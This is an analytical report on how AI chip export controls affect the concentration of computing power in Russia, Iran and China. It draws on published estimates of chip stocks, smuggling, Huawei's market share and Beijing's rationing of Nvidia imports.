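There is little evidence about smaller Russian developers. They can download the same Qwen models that T-Bank and MTS use and adapt them with few chips, so the chip shortage needn't stop them from making products. But it makes it harder for any of them to train a large model and rival Sberbank.

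They also had other troubles. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers, roughly a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. Western investors pulled out, and the central bank's interest rate reached 21% in late 2024, which is ruinous for a loss-making company that has to borrow. Egorov and colleagues found losses among science and technology firms, but they didn't study AI developers separately, so their findings don't settle the question.

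Researchers could separate these causes by comparing startups that train their own models with startups that adapt existing ones. Both kinds lost staff and investors, but only those that train their own models need thousands of chips. If those startups have failed much more often than the others since 2022, the chip shortage is a likely reason. Without such a comparison, the evidence supports at most the claim that the shortage reinforced the lead of companies already ahead.

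### Iran's state computing projects

Iranian developers have never been able to buy AI chips freely, because the United States has banned most trade with Iran since 1995. Iran therefore offers no clean comparison of AI development before and after controls. Its developers also cannot use American cloud services. The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025) reports that buyers have paid three times the world price for Nvidia chips on the grey market. Alireza Karami, an expert on industrial AI, told the newspaper that developers ended up with "smuggled chips and second-tier solutions".

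Iran's government responded by planning its own computing centers. In February 2025 an official announced three "GPU farms", or data centers full of AI chips, with the first due at a university in May, according to ANA's *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI* (2025). Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* reports that by August Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science, was promising a national farm by late September and said the government had already obtained the equipment.

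Officials have been vague about how many chips they have. In an earlier report, *Iran plans GPU data center to host national AI system*, Data Center Dynamics couldn't establish which chips the first center would use. Afshin unveiled a national AI platform in March 2025, and *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, an official account from CISTC, says a "robust" GPU farm made it possible. This is hard to reconcile with the national farm still being months away in August, unless the platform ran on a smaller one.

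Officials talked of investing $20 billion in AI but set aside only $115 million, according to The National. At $90,000 per chip, three times a world price of $30,000, the whole $115 million would buy fewer than 1,300 chips, far too few to match the leading developers elsewhere.

Officials also decide who may use this computing power. A presidential-level body oversees AI work in universities, industry and government. Iran International reports that the plan for the national platform gave access first to specialists and "knowledge-based companies", and only later to the public. "Knowledge-based" is an official status that companies apply for, so a startup's early access to the platform depended partly on a government certificate.

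The Iranian state also wants AI for its own purposes. Mehdi Bakhtiari, a military commentator, told The National that Iran had made its fastest progress in drones. In *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), Recorded Future judges it very likely that the government has increased its efforts to use AI to enforce morality rules and monitor opponents. A state with these aims would probably have built its own computing centers even if it could have bought chips openly.

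The US Treasury exempts many internet and educational services from sanctions, but *The Right to Science Under Siege* (Jafarbeklou, 2026), by a researcher based in Iran, describes academics who remain cut off because foreign companies comply more strictly than the rules require. Some universities are also sanctioned directly. The United States, the European Union and Britain have sanctioned Sharif University of Technology in Tehran over alleged links to military and nuclear work, according to *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (The Boston Globe, 2026).

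On April 6, 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, an airstrike hit Sharif's data center, which also supports the national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The university's president wrote in an open letter that the strike had destroyed servers and research data built up over decades, and that American and Israeli attacks had hit more than thirty educational institutions in five weeks (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). Israel said it was attacking military infrastructure inside universities. A Sharif economics professor told the Associated Press that the place was "purely academic" (Arab Times, *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026). Any comparison of Iranian AI in 2025 and 2026 will therefore reflect the effects of bombing as well as sanctions.

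Iran does have small private developers. A few young programmers made Rakhsh AI, a Persian-language chatbot designed to work on the country's domestic internet. Sanctions may even have helped them by keeping Western competitors away, although foreign models are getting better at Persian. The National's sources also blame the industry's problems on power cuts, weak demand for AI graduates and emigration, and only some of these have much to do with sanctions. State-run Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Sharif had opened an energy-industry AI center with a private company, so universities and private businesses are still working together.

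It is unclear how many chips private companies, the armed forces and the Revolutionary Guards' businesses hold. A chip price three times the world level puts a small company at a disadvantage whether or not officials favor anyone.

### Central control before the shortage

In all three countries, the largest known computing projects belonged to the state or to companies that needed its goodwill, and officials gained or kept a say in who got the best machines. Restrictions didn't make any of the countries self-sufficient. All three kept using foreign technology, whether by copying IBM's computers, adapting Qwen or smuggling Nvidia's chips.

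The cases are much less consistent on the number of developers. Soviet planners deliberately reduced the number of civilian computer designs. Russia's leading AI companies are mostly the ones that owned its biggest supercomputers in 2021, although several have since changed owners. Iran started with so little computing power that it hardly had an industry to concentrate, and small teams there still release products.

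None of the three cases can isolate the effect of chip controls, mainly because the state was already powerful when the shortage began. The Soviet government owned every computer factory before CoCom existed. Sberbank was state-controlled and had plenty of chips before 2022, and Iran's government has dominated its economy since the 1979 revolution. War then changed who owned Russian companies and destroyed Iranian servers. In each case, we would expect much the same history whether the embargo led the state to take charge of AI or computing or the state would have done so anyway.

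China is a better test. The United States blacklisted some Chinese companies in 2019, including Huawei and the AI firm SenseTime. But until October 2022, most of China's large private technology companies and its growing number of AI startups could buy Nvidia's best chips without approval from either government.

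## Counts of who makes and who holds AI chips in China

Before October 2022, Chinese companies bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia. By April 2026, legal purchases from foreign chipmakers supplied only about a sixth of the compute they could use, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The rest came from smugglers, Chinese chipmakers and data centers abroad. Researchers can estimate how much came from each source and which chipmakers lead, but they know far less about which Chinese companies hold the chips.

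### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counted the chips from each source and converted them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak amount of 8-bit arithmetic that a single Nvidia H100 can perform per second. The total came to about 2.8 million:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
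| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. In the two years before the first controls, Chinese buyers acquired Nvidia A100s equivalent to about 62,000 H100s. Over the next year they bought A800s and the stronger H800s equivalent to about 155,000 H100s, and later H20s equivalent to another 224,000. Most of China's legal purchases therefore came after the controls began. Counting in H100-equivalents also undervalues the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has plenty of fast memory. ChinaTalk argues that it may run a trained model better than an H100 does.

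ChinaTalk used Monte Carlo simulations for its estimates of rented chips and of smuggled chips in 2025. An analyst sets a plausible range for each unknown, a computer picks values from those ranges many thousands of times, and the spread of the results gives the error range. The largest uncertainty in the rental estimate is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. The estimate also includes a multiplier, close to guesswork, for undiscovered rentals.

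The range for the total is probably too wide, because its ends match the sums of the four lowest and the four highest figures, as if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

A companion article in ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing the chips do. Chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services would require about 237,000 H100-equivalents running at full capacity around the clock. Since such chips run at about 55% of capacity, the services would need 431,000, and training brings the total to about 558,000. The article then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million. Assuming 15% would give 3.7 million, and 25% would give 2.2 million. Because the result depends so much on this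 assumption, the match between the two articles is weak evidence that either is right.

Other counts are better checks on ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, which would be about 9% of a world total of 20 million. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organization Epoch AI, puts China's share of the world's AI compute since 2022 at about 10%, based mainly on customs records. Official Chinese figures are lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a national total of 788 exaflops in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s, and a forecast of 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year. Official statistics probably miss most smuggled chips, but ChinaTalk's figure is higher even with smuggled chips excluded, so it may include chips that companies had bought but not yet installed.

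### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two methods. One starts with court cases and press investigations about chips that left the legal supply chain outside China, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then scaled this up to include undiscovered smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is discovered. The estimate is eight times as high at 10% as at 80%. This method gave a median of about 530,000.

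The other method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one handles, which gave about 700,000 chips. The two methods are not fully independent, because both rely partly on press reports and may count some of the same chips.

Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in more powerful chips. Their chip counts are closer, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for ChinaTalk. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after a single American indictment. Trade records support the view that smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only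 $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling may have slowed centralization. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and a broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. A startup with money could apparently get chips this way without asking an official, as in the simple model of smuggling described earlier.

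The supply behind these sellers looks much more concentrated. Two cases make up almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. The other rests on press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Investigators notice large schemes more easily than small ones, so the list probably overstates the concentration. But if a few channels do carry most of the supply, closing one could leave many small buyers without chips.

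### Huawei's share of Chinese chipmaking

Huawei accounts for about 701,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies have made, or 77.5%. T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, has 7.8% and Cambricon 4.9%. Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin have about 2.9% each, and five smaller companies share the remaining 4%. The Herfindahl index is

H = 77.5² + 7.8² + 4.9² + 2.9² + 2.9² + … ≈ 6,110

American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. But the result depends heavily on how the chips are counted. If we count the chips in ChinaTalk's figures without weighting them by speed, Huawei's share falls to 51% and the index to about 3,160, because Huawei's 910C counts for about five times as much compute as the average T-Head chip. Peak speed may also overstate what Huawei's chips can do, since its software is less mature than Nvidia's. If Huawei's chips reached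 only half their specified speed and its Chinese rivals' chips reached all of theirs, Huawei's share would be 63% and the index about 4,300.

Recent sales don't suggest that Huawei is driving out other Chinese chipmakers. In 2025 Huawei shipped 812,000 of the 1.65 million Chinese-made chips, or 49%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. In the first half of 2026 it shipped 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks also increased their shipments. If AMD kept the 4% of the Chinese market it had in 2025, Huawei's share of Chinese-made chips fell to about 45%. But DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Huawei will ship more than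 half of China's high-end chips in 2026, so its lead may be greater among the chips that matter most for training.

### From one dominant supplier to two

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, as *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports. Huang opposes the controls and has a reason to stress what Nvidia lost. But even a share of 80% would have meant a Herfindahl index of at least 6,400, and the market as a whole is much less concentrated now:

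| Market | Largest supplier | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| China before the controls, at Huang's 95% for Nvidia | Nvidia | About 9,000 |
| Chips shipped in China in 2025 | Nvidia, 55% | About 3,500 |
| Chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Nvidia, 34% | 2,040 to 2,400 |
| Compute inside China, early 2026 | Nvidia, 49% | About 3,900 |
| Chinese-made compute only | Huawei, 77.5% | About 6,110 |

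The index for compute inside China uses ChinaTalk's estimates and treats all smuggled chips as Nvidia's. The indexes for shipments use IDC's figures. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of 2026, although an American official told Congress in July that exports of the H200 had been minimal. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which products it had counted or whether they included Nvidia's most advanced chips. The brokerage Bernstein expects a much smaller role for Nvidia, with its share falling to about 8% in 2026 and Huawei's reaching about 50%, according to InternetUA's *Huawei витісняє Nvidia з китайського ринку чипів для ШІ* (2026).

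The controls have helped turn a market dominated by Nvidia into one with two large suppliers and about ten small ones. But this depends on foreign chips continuing to arrive. If every foreign source closed, new supply would come only from Chinese companies, and Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute they have made. Partial controls may therefore spread the market among more suppliers, while complete controls may concentrate it again around Huawei, which Beijing can influence.

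### What happens if rented chips disappear

Chinese-made chips supply about 32% of the compute available to Chinese companies (904,000 out of roughly 2.84 million). If these companies lost all access to rented chips abroad, the total would fall to about 1.82 million and the Chinese-made share would rise to 50% without Chinese factories making any more chips. That share would be 45% using Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, and between 31% and 55% across the estimate's full range.

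A complete loss is the extreme case, because the American rule of November 2026 still allows small rentals and lets larger providers apply for licenses. But even a partial loss would make developers more dependent on Chinese chipmakers and on imports, which officials can control more easily than rentals abroad.

Signal delay seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle for Chinese companies that use rented chips abroad for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data center, and the developer in China only has to send instructions and collect results. China's limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger problem.

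The known overseas projects belong mostly to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, so these companies could lose the most compute. They might then take back chips in China that they now rent to independent developers, which would leave even developers that had never rented compute abroad with less of it.

Huawei could in theory replace much of the lost compute. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth about 880,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 4% of the compute Nvidia will sell worldwide. But many of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip, the 910C, found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 depend on old stocks of Korean memory and on memory smuggled in 2025, and it expects the stocks to run out in 2026. If Huawei could use only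 Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

### State money for chipmakers

China's government was spending heavily on chipmaking long before the 2022 controls. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts public funding for the effort that began in 2014 at about $150 billion. The goal was for Chinese chips to meet 70% of Chinese demand by the end of 2025, but they met only about 30%.

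Subsidies alone had not persuaded Chinese companies to buy Chinese products. Chinese firms supplied only 10% to 15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls, then 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. CSIS argues that the threat of being cut off from foreign suppliers created the demand that subsidies could not. The timing fits, but procurement mandates became stricter and Chinese products improved in the same years, so the controls did not cause all of the increase.

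SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, matters most for concentration. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* estimates that China makes about 1% of the world's leading-edge AI chips, and names only SMIC as the maker. Chinese chip designers that can no longer use TSMC therefore have few alternatives, and twenty competing designers could all end up waiting for SMIC to make their chips.

The Chinese state was a major owner of SMIC before the United States blacklisted the company in December 2020. Datang, a state-owned telecom equipment company, became SMIC's largest shareholder in 2008, and China's national chip fund bought a stake in 2015. In May 2020 state funds agreed to put another $2.25 billion into SMIC's advanced plant in Shanghai. Rules that came later can't have caused the state's ownership, although the May 2020 investment followed the American blacklisting of Huawei, one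 of SMIC's customers.

Huawei says its employees own it through a trade union body, and the state is not a declared shareholder, but the company depends on the state in other ways. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, said in 2023 that Huawei was receiving an estimated $30 billion in state funding to build chip factories. The association's members compete with Huawei, and Huawei doesn't publish enough information to check the figure.

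Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, shows how an American restriction can lead directly to state ownership. By 2020 US rules had cut Huawei off from the chips it needed for phones, and Honor was running out of them too. That November Huawei sold the brand, reportedly for about $15 billion, to a new company owned by more than thirty of Honor's agents and dealers and a business belonging to the city of Shenzhen. Honor could then buy American phone chips again.

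The sale increased state ownership but added an independent company to the phone market, so one kind of centralization rose while another fell. It also restored the missing input, which shielding usually can't do, because the rules applied to Huawei by name. A new owner would not help an AI developer today, since the chip controls cover every company headquartered in China.

State money has also reached Huawei's smaller rivals. WireScreen traces the ownership of Biren and Moore Threads, two chip designers usually described as private, to the national chip fund and provincial investment vehicles. WireScreen doesn't show that these investors run the companies, but a count of independent chipmakers wouldn't show how many of them share an investor. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that China tends to funnel resources to a few national champions, but the state investment in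 Biren and Moore Threads suggests that it also supports some alternatives.

### Which companies hold the chips

Nobody has published a count of how many AI chips each Chinese owner holds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the most detailed public database, lists American companies individually but puts all Chinese buyers into a single group. That group includes companies because they are based in China, so it doesn't measure state ownership. The database also credits rented chips to the company that rents them out, not to the developer that uses them. It therefore can't provide a Herfindahl index for Chinese holders or show how that index has changed since 2022.

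Spending is the best substitute for counts of who holds the chips. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expects investment in China's AI infrastructure to double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, with ByteDance contributing the largest share of the increase. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested 208 billion yuan in the first half of the year. If they spent the same again in the second half, and all of it on AI, they would account for about 45% of the expected national total. ByteDance, Huawei and the three state-owned telecom companies (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) make up much of the rest.

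The chip shortage has affected even the largest companies unequally. Tencent's investment declined during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. Alibaba could design its own through T-Head and had better access to data centers abroad. Baidu has a similar advantage through Kunlunxin. Independent developers have no chip unit, so the controls favor companies that make both chips and models, which few Chinese companies can afford to do.

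Chinese-made chips also seem to be going to large buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei based its 2026 revenue forecast on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other big technology firms. Huawei could be serving its biggest customers first, or small developers could have never placed large orders. Huawei also holds chips itself, in a data center full of its own chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that this center has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX.

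Using public purchasing records, the American research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. These records cover very few chips compared with the hundreds of thousands that were smuggled, whose final owners are mostly unknown.

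Money also limits who can hold chips. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over in 2025 after paying for their operations and investments, but were 16 billion yuan short in the first half of 2026. They can cover such a gap with shopping and advertising income, bank loans or new shares. Zhipu and MiniMax, the two independent developers in Rhodium Group's survey, are much smaller and buy a lot of compute from the platform companies. These two developers could not have matched Alibaba's purchases even if unlimited chips had been for sale.

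Rhodium Group also expects state investment to stay focused on chips rather than on the companies that build leading models. If so, state ownership would grow mainly among chipmakers and would affect developers indirectly, through what those chipmakers sell and to whom.

### Concentration in the United States

American companies have faced no controls on the chips they buy, but Epoch AI estimates that just five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Data centers are so expensive that large companies with steady profits would probably dominate ownership in China too, with or without export controls.

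The increase from 63% to 71% is weaker evidence for the effect of scale than it seems, because both figures are shares of a world total and the controls reduced what China could buy. If, to use invented numbers, China's share of world compute had fallen from 15% to 8% over the same period, the five companies' share of compute outside China would have risen only from 74% to 77%. More than half of the apparent increase would then come from China's falling share rather than from American companies pulling ahead of smaller rivals at home.

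Even so, a share of about three-quarters without any shortage is high, so finding that five companies hold most of China's chips would not, by itself, count against the controls. Scale can't explain Huawei's rise in the same way, because Nvidia had far greater economies of scale and would probably have kept most of the Chinese market under free trade.

Concentrated chip ownership also hasn't prevented independent American developers from competing. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, although several of these companies also build their own models. Chinese independents rent from potential rivals too, but in China the owners are short of chips themselves.

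## Records of how the Chinese government rations chips

Officials in Beijing now decide who may legally import Nvidia's AI chips, and so far they have used that power mostly to keep chips out. The companies known to have received chips are large private ones, so the system has made developers more dependent on the government without putting them under state ownership. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, because Chinese officials usually give companies instructions about chip imports in private.

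### Advice against buying the H20

In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. They used "window guidance", informal advice that companies ignore at their own risk. The advice had little effect at first. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) puts Nvidia's 2024 earnings from H20 sales in China at $12 billion to $15 billion.

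The Chinese government became much stricter in the summer of 2025. The US government had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April but said in July that it would license them. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Chinese officials told AI companies not to buy the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings.

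In September 2025 the same regulator reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Customs officers stepped up their checks on chip shipments that autumn. These measures mainly benefited Chinese chipmakers. At this stage officials gave all buyers much the same advice, so no developer could gain an advantage over its rivals by winning an official's favor.

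### Case-by-case approval of the H200

President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200. This gave Beijing a more difficult choice, because the H200 is much more powerful than any chip Chinese companies make in large numbers. The government's first response was contradictory. In mid-January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had told clearance agents they could not bring in H200s. About two weeks later it reported that the government had approved more than 400,000 of them for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek also had approval, on conditions that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, was still working out.

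Brookings reports that Chinese companies had not bought any H200s by mid-May despite the January approvals, and exports were still minimal in July.

Chinese officials made a narrower offer that month, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). They told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference, which means running a trained model.

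By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The NDRC decided on each purchase separately. It also wanted companies to keep in Hong Kong most of the chips it let them buy, but Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them. Tencent received chips although the July account did not name it, and no report confirms that DeepSeek received any.

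Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That is at least three times the number Beijing was expected to admit, according to the July account. Neither the NDRC nor the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology commented.

Nvidia's accounts also suggest that few chips got through. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip sold for $30,000, that would be at most 80,000 H200s. Nvidia then stopped shipping them and gave no reason, so we can't tell whether Beijing's restrictions caused the halt.

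### What an import approval is worth

An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier, AsiaOne reports. Suppose a company with an approval pays 2 million yuan, roughly the unofficial price in 2025. It saves 4 million yuan on each server. A delivery of 10,000 chips fills 1,250 servers, so the approval is worth

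1,250 × 4 million = 5 billion yuan

or about $750 million. This is probably too high, because licensed servers may have become more expensive too, and the unofficial price would fall if officials released the chips in Hong Kong. But even a fifth of that amount would be a very large gift for most startups.

The known recipients don't fit the usual picture of rent capture, in which a ruler rewards state companies or relatives. None of the companies named in these reports is state-owned. ByteDance and Tencent could have received chips because of political connections, but they are also among the few Chinese companies that can use 10,000 chips immediately. DeepSeek's place on the July list suggests that officials also considered technical ability. There is no public evidence that any of these companies paid or lobbied for approval.

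US licensing also favored large companies. By May, Washington had licensed sales to about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com. Each could buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware. A startup outside this group couldn't legally buy the chips from Nvidia even if the NDRC supported its plans. Part of the concentration in H200 purchases therefore comes from US licensing.

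### Six million orders for a weaker chip

Chinese companies have also tried to buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that needs no special American license and is made for powerful office computers rather than large AI data centers. In *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, Liu reported in September 2026 that the Chinese government had signaled it might let some companies buy the card.

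By October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over three million of these cards, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million. One source said Nvidia expected to make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027, and another said partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for.

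The orders probably exaggerate demand. A company that needs 50,000 cards and expects Nvidia to fill 5% of its order has reason to order a million. The firms Krueger described built unneeded factories for a similar reason. A million cards would cost $11.4 billion, and few sellers would take an order that size from a startup seriously. The way Nvidia divides scarce cards among buyers could therefore favor platform companies, whatever Beijing decides.

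### Queues for Chinese chips

A developer that can't import Nvidia's chips has to wait for Chinese ones. In August 2026, Liang reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that Huawei had no more of these chips to sell. In October, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company's supply of AI chips still fell far short of domestic demand (Huxiu, *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, 2026).

Huawei's prices have risen as well. Quotes for its Ascend 950DT went up by 20% to 50% in two months, and the price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to over 80,000. Huxiu attributes the increases mainly to the cost of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei therefore can't keep the whole increase as profit, but startups still have to pay it.

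SMIC, which makes most of China's advanced chips, has little spare capacity. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, quote Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho as saying that SMIC is operating at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The 98% probably covers all of SMIC's factories, most of which make older kinds of chips, so the waiting times are better evidence of a shortage of advanced chips. A senior Huawei executive has also said that China's advanced factories can't meet the demand for both phone chips and AI chips.

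DeepSeek's chief executive was more optimistic about Huawei. He told investors that he expected it to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Both accounts could be right if DeepSeek ordered long ago or if the first delivery is small.

The best evidence that officials prioritize some companies over others concerns chip designers. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the government had begun to intervene in how SMIC allocated its production, giving priority to Huawei. If so, a rival designer with good engineers and willing customers may still be unable to get its chips made. Officials can strengthen Huawei this way without buying a share in it.

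No comparable record shows which customers Huawei supplies first, but Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI models. Brookings notes that these companies would rather not rely on a competitor for chips. Import restrictions therefore make Chinese developers more dependent on a private rival as well as on officials.

### Rules that favor Chinese chips

In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had gone further with data centers it funds, ordering new ones to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Many private data centers in China have received some public money, so the order could affect them too.

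Shanghai's government had already set a target for Chinese chips to make up more than half of those in its AI computing centers by 2025. Later in 2025, several provinces reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. The discount also made up for the cost of the extra electricity that running a model on Chinese chips usually takes.

These rules guarantee sales for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, but they leave state-funded data centers with weaker chips than a private company can get by importing, smuggling or renting abroad. The rules seem meant mainly to build up Chinese chipmaking, with state data centers as the first customers. If officials mainly wanted to help state bodies overtake private developers, they would more likely reserve Nvidia's chips for those bodies.

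### Vouchers and public computing networks

Some official measures help smaller developers. Many Chinese cities give companies "computing vouchers", which pay part of the cost of renting AI chips. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that at least 17 cities had promised vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. Later programs were larger. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year, Hangzhou 250 million a year, mainly for small and medium-sized firms, and Shanghai announced 600 million in July 2025.

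The city of Shenzhen pays up to half the price of a contract to train a model, or up to 60% for startups, with a limit of 10 million yuan per recipient. This could help a startup outbid a larger company. A startup with 6 million yuan of its own could offer 15 million if the city paid the other 9 million, which is 60%.

But the sums are small. At the 60% rate, the 10-million-yuan limit supports a contract of about 16.7 million yuan, or $2.5 million. Assuming an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, that buys a million chip-hours, or about 114 chips running for a year. This is enough to adapt an existing open-weight model or train a small one, but not to compete with the leading developers. The three cities' programs total 1.35 billion yuan, or 0.14% of the 932 billion that Rhodium Group expects China to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026.

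Vouchers also don't increase the supply of chips. If every renter receives the same discount while the supply stays fixed, rents rise and chip owners collect most of the subsidy. A voucher is useless when nobody will rent out good chips. According to the Financial Times, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had restricted rentals of their Nvidia chips by early 2024 to keep them for their own work and important clients.

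Public computing networks could do more, because many Chinese data centers are often idle. In 2022 the government started "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a program that directs data center construction to eight regional hubs. By July 2025 officials were planning a national network to sell unused capacity, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was working on it with the three state telecom companies. They aimed to connect public computing centers by 2028.

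If the network works, a startup could rent chips from it rather than from a platform company that sells a competing chatbot. That would help keep the number of developers from falling. But the startup would then depend on state companies, and it would mostly get Chinese chips and older Nvidia chips that others had left unused. Idle chips pooled across several cities are also much better suited to running models than to training a large one, which needs many chips with fast connections between them.

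### Would Beijing have rationed chips anyway?

China wanted to replace foreign chips long before the American chip rules of October 2022. A national science plan from 2006 promoted "indigenous innovation". The government set up its national chip fund in 2014 and the next year announced Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with ambitious targets for domestic production. In 2019 it reportedly ordered government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. In September 2022 it told state companies to replace foreign software by 2027.

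Some of these policies were reactions to American restrictions. In 2015 the United States blocked sales of Intel processors to Chinese supercomputing centers. It cut off the telecom company ZTE for several months in 2018 and restricted Huawei from 2019. The 2006 plan and the 2014 fund came before these restrictions, so the restrictions could not have caused them.

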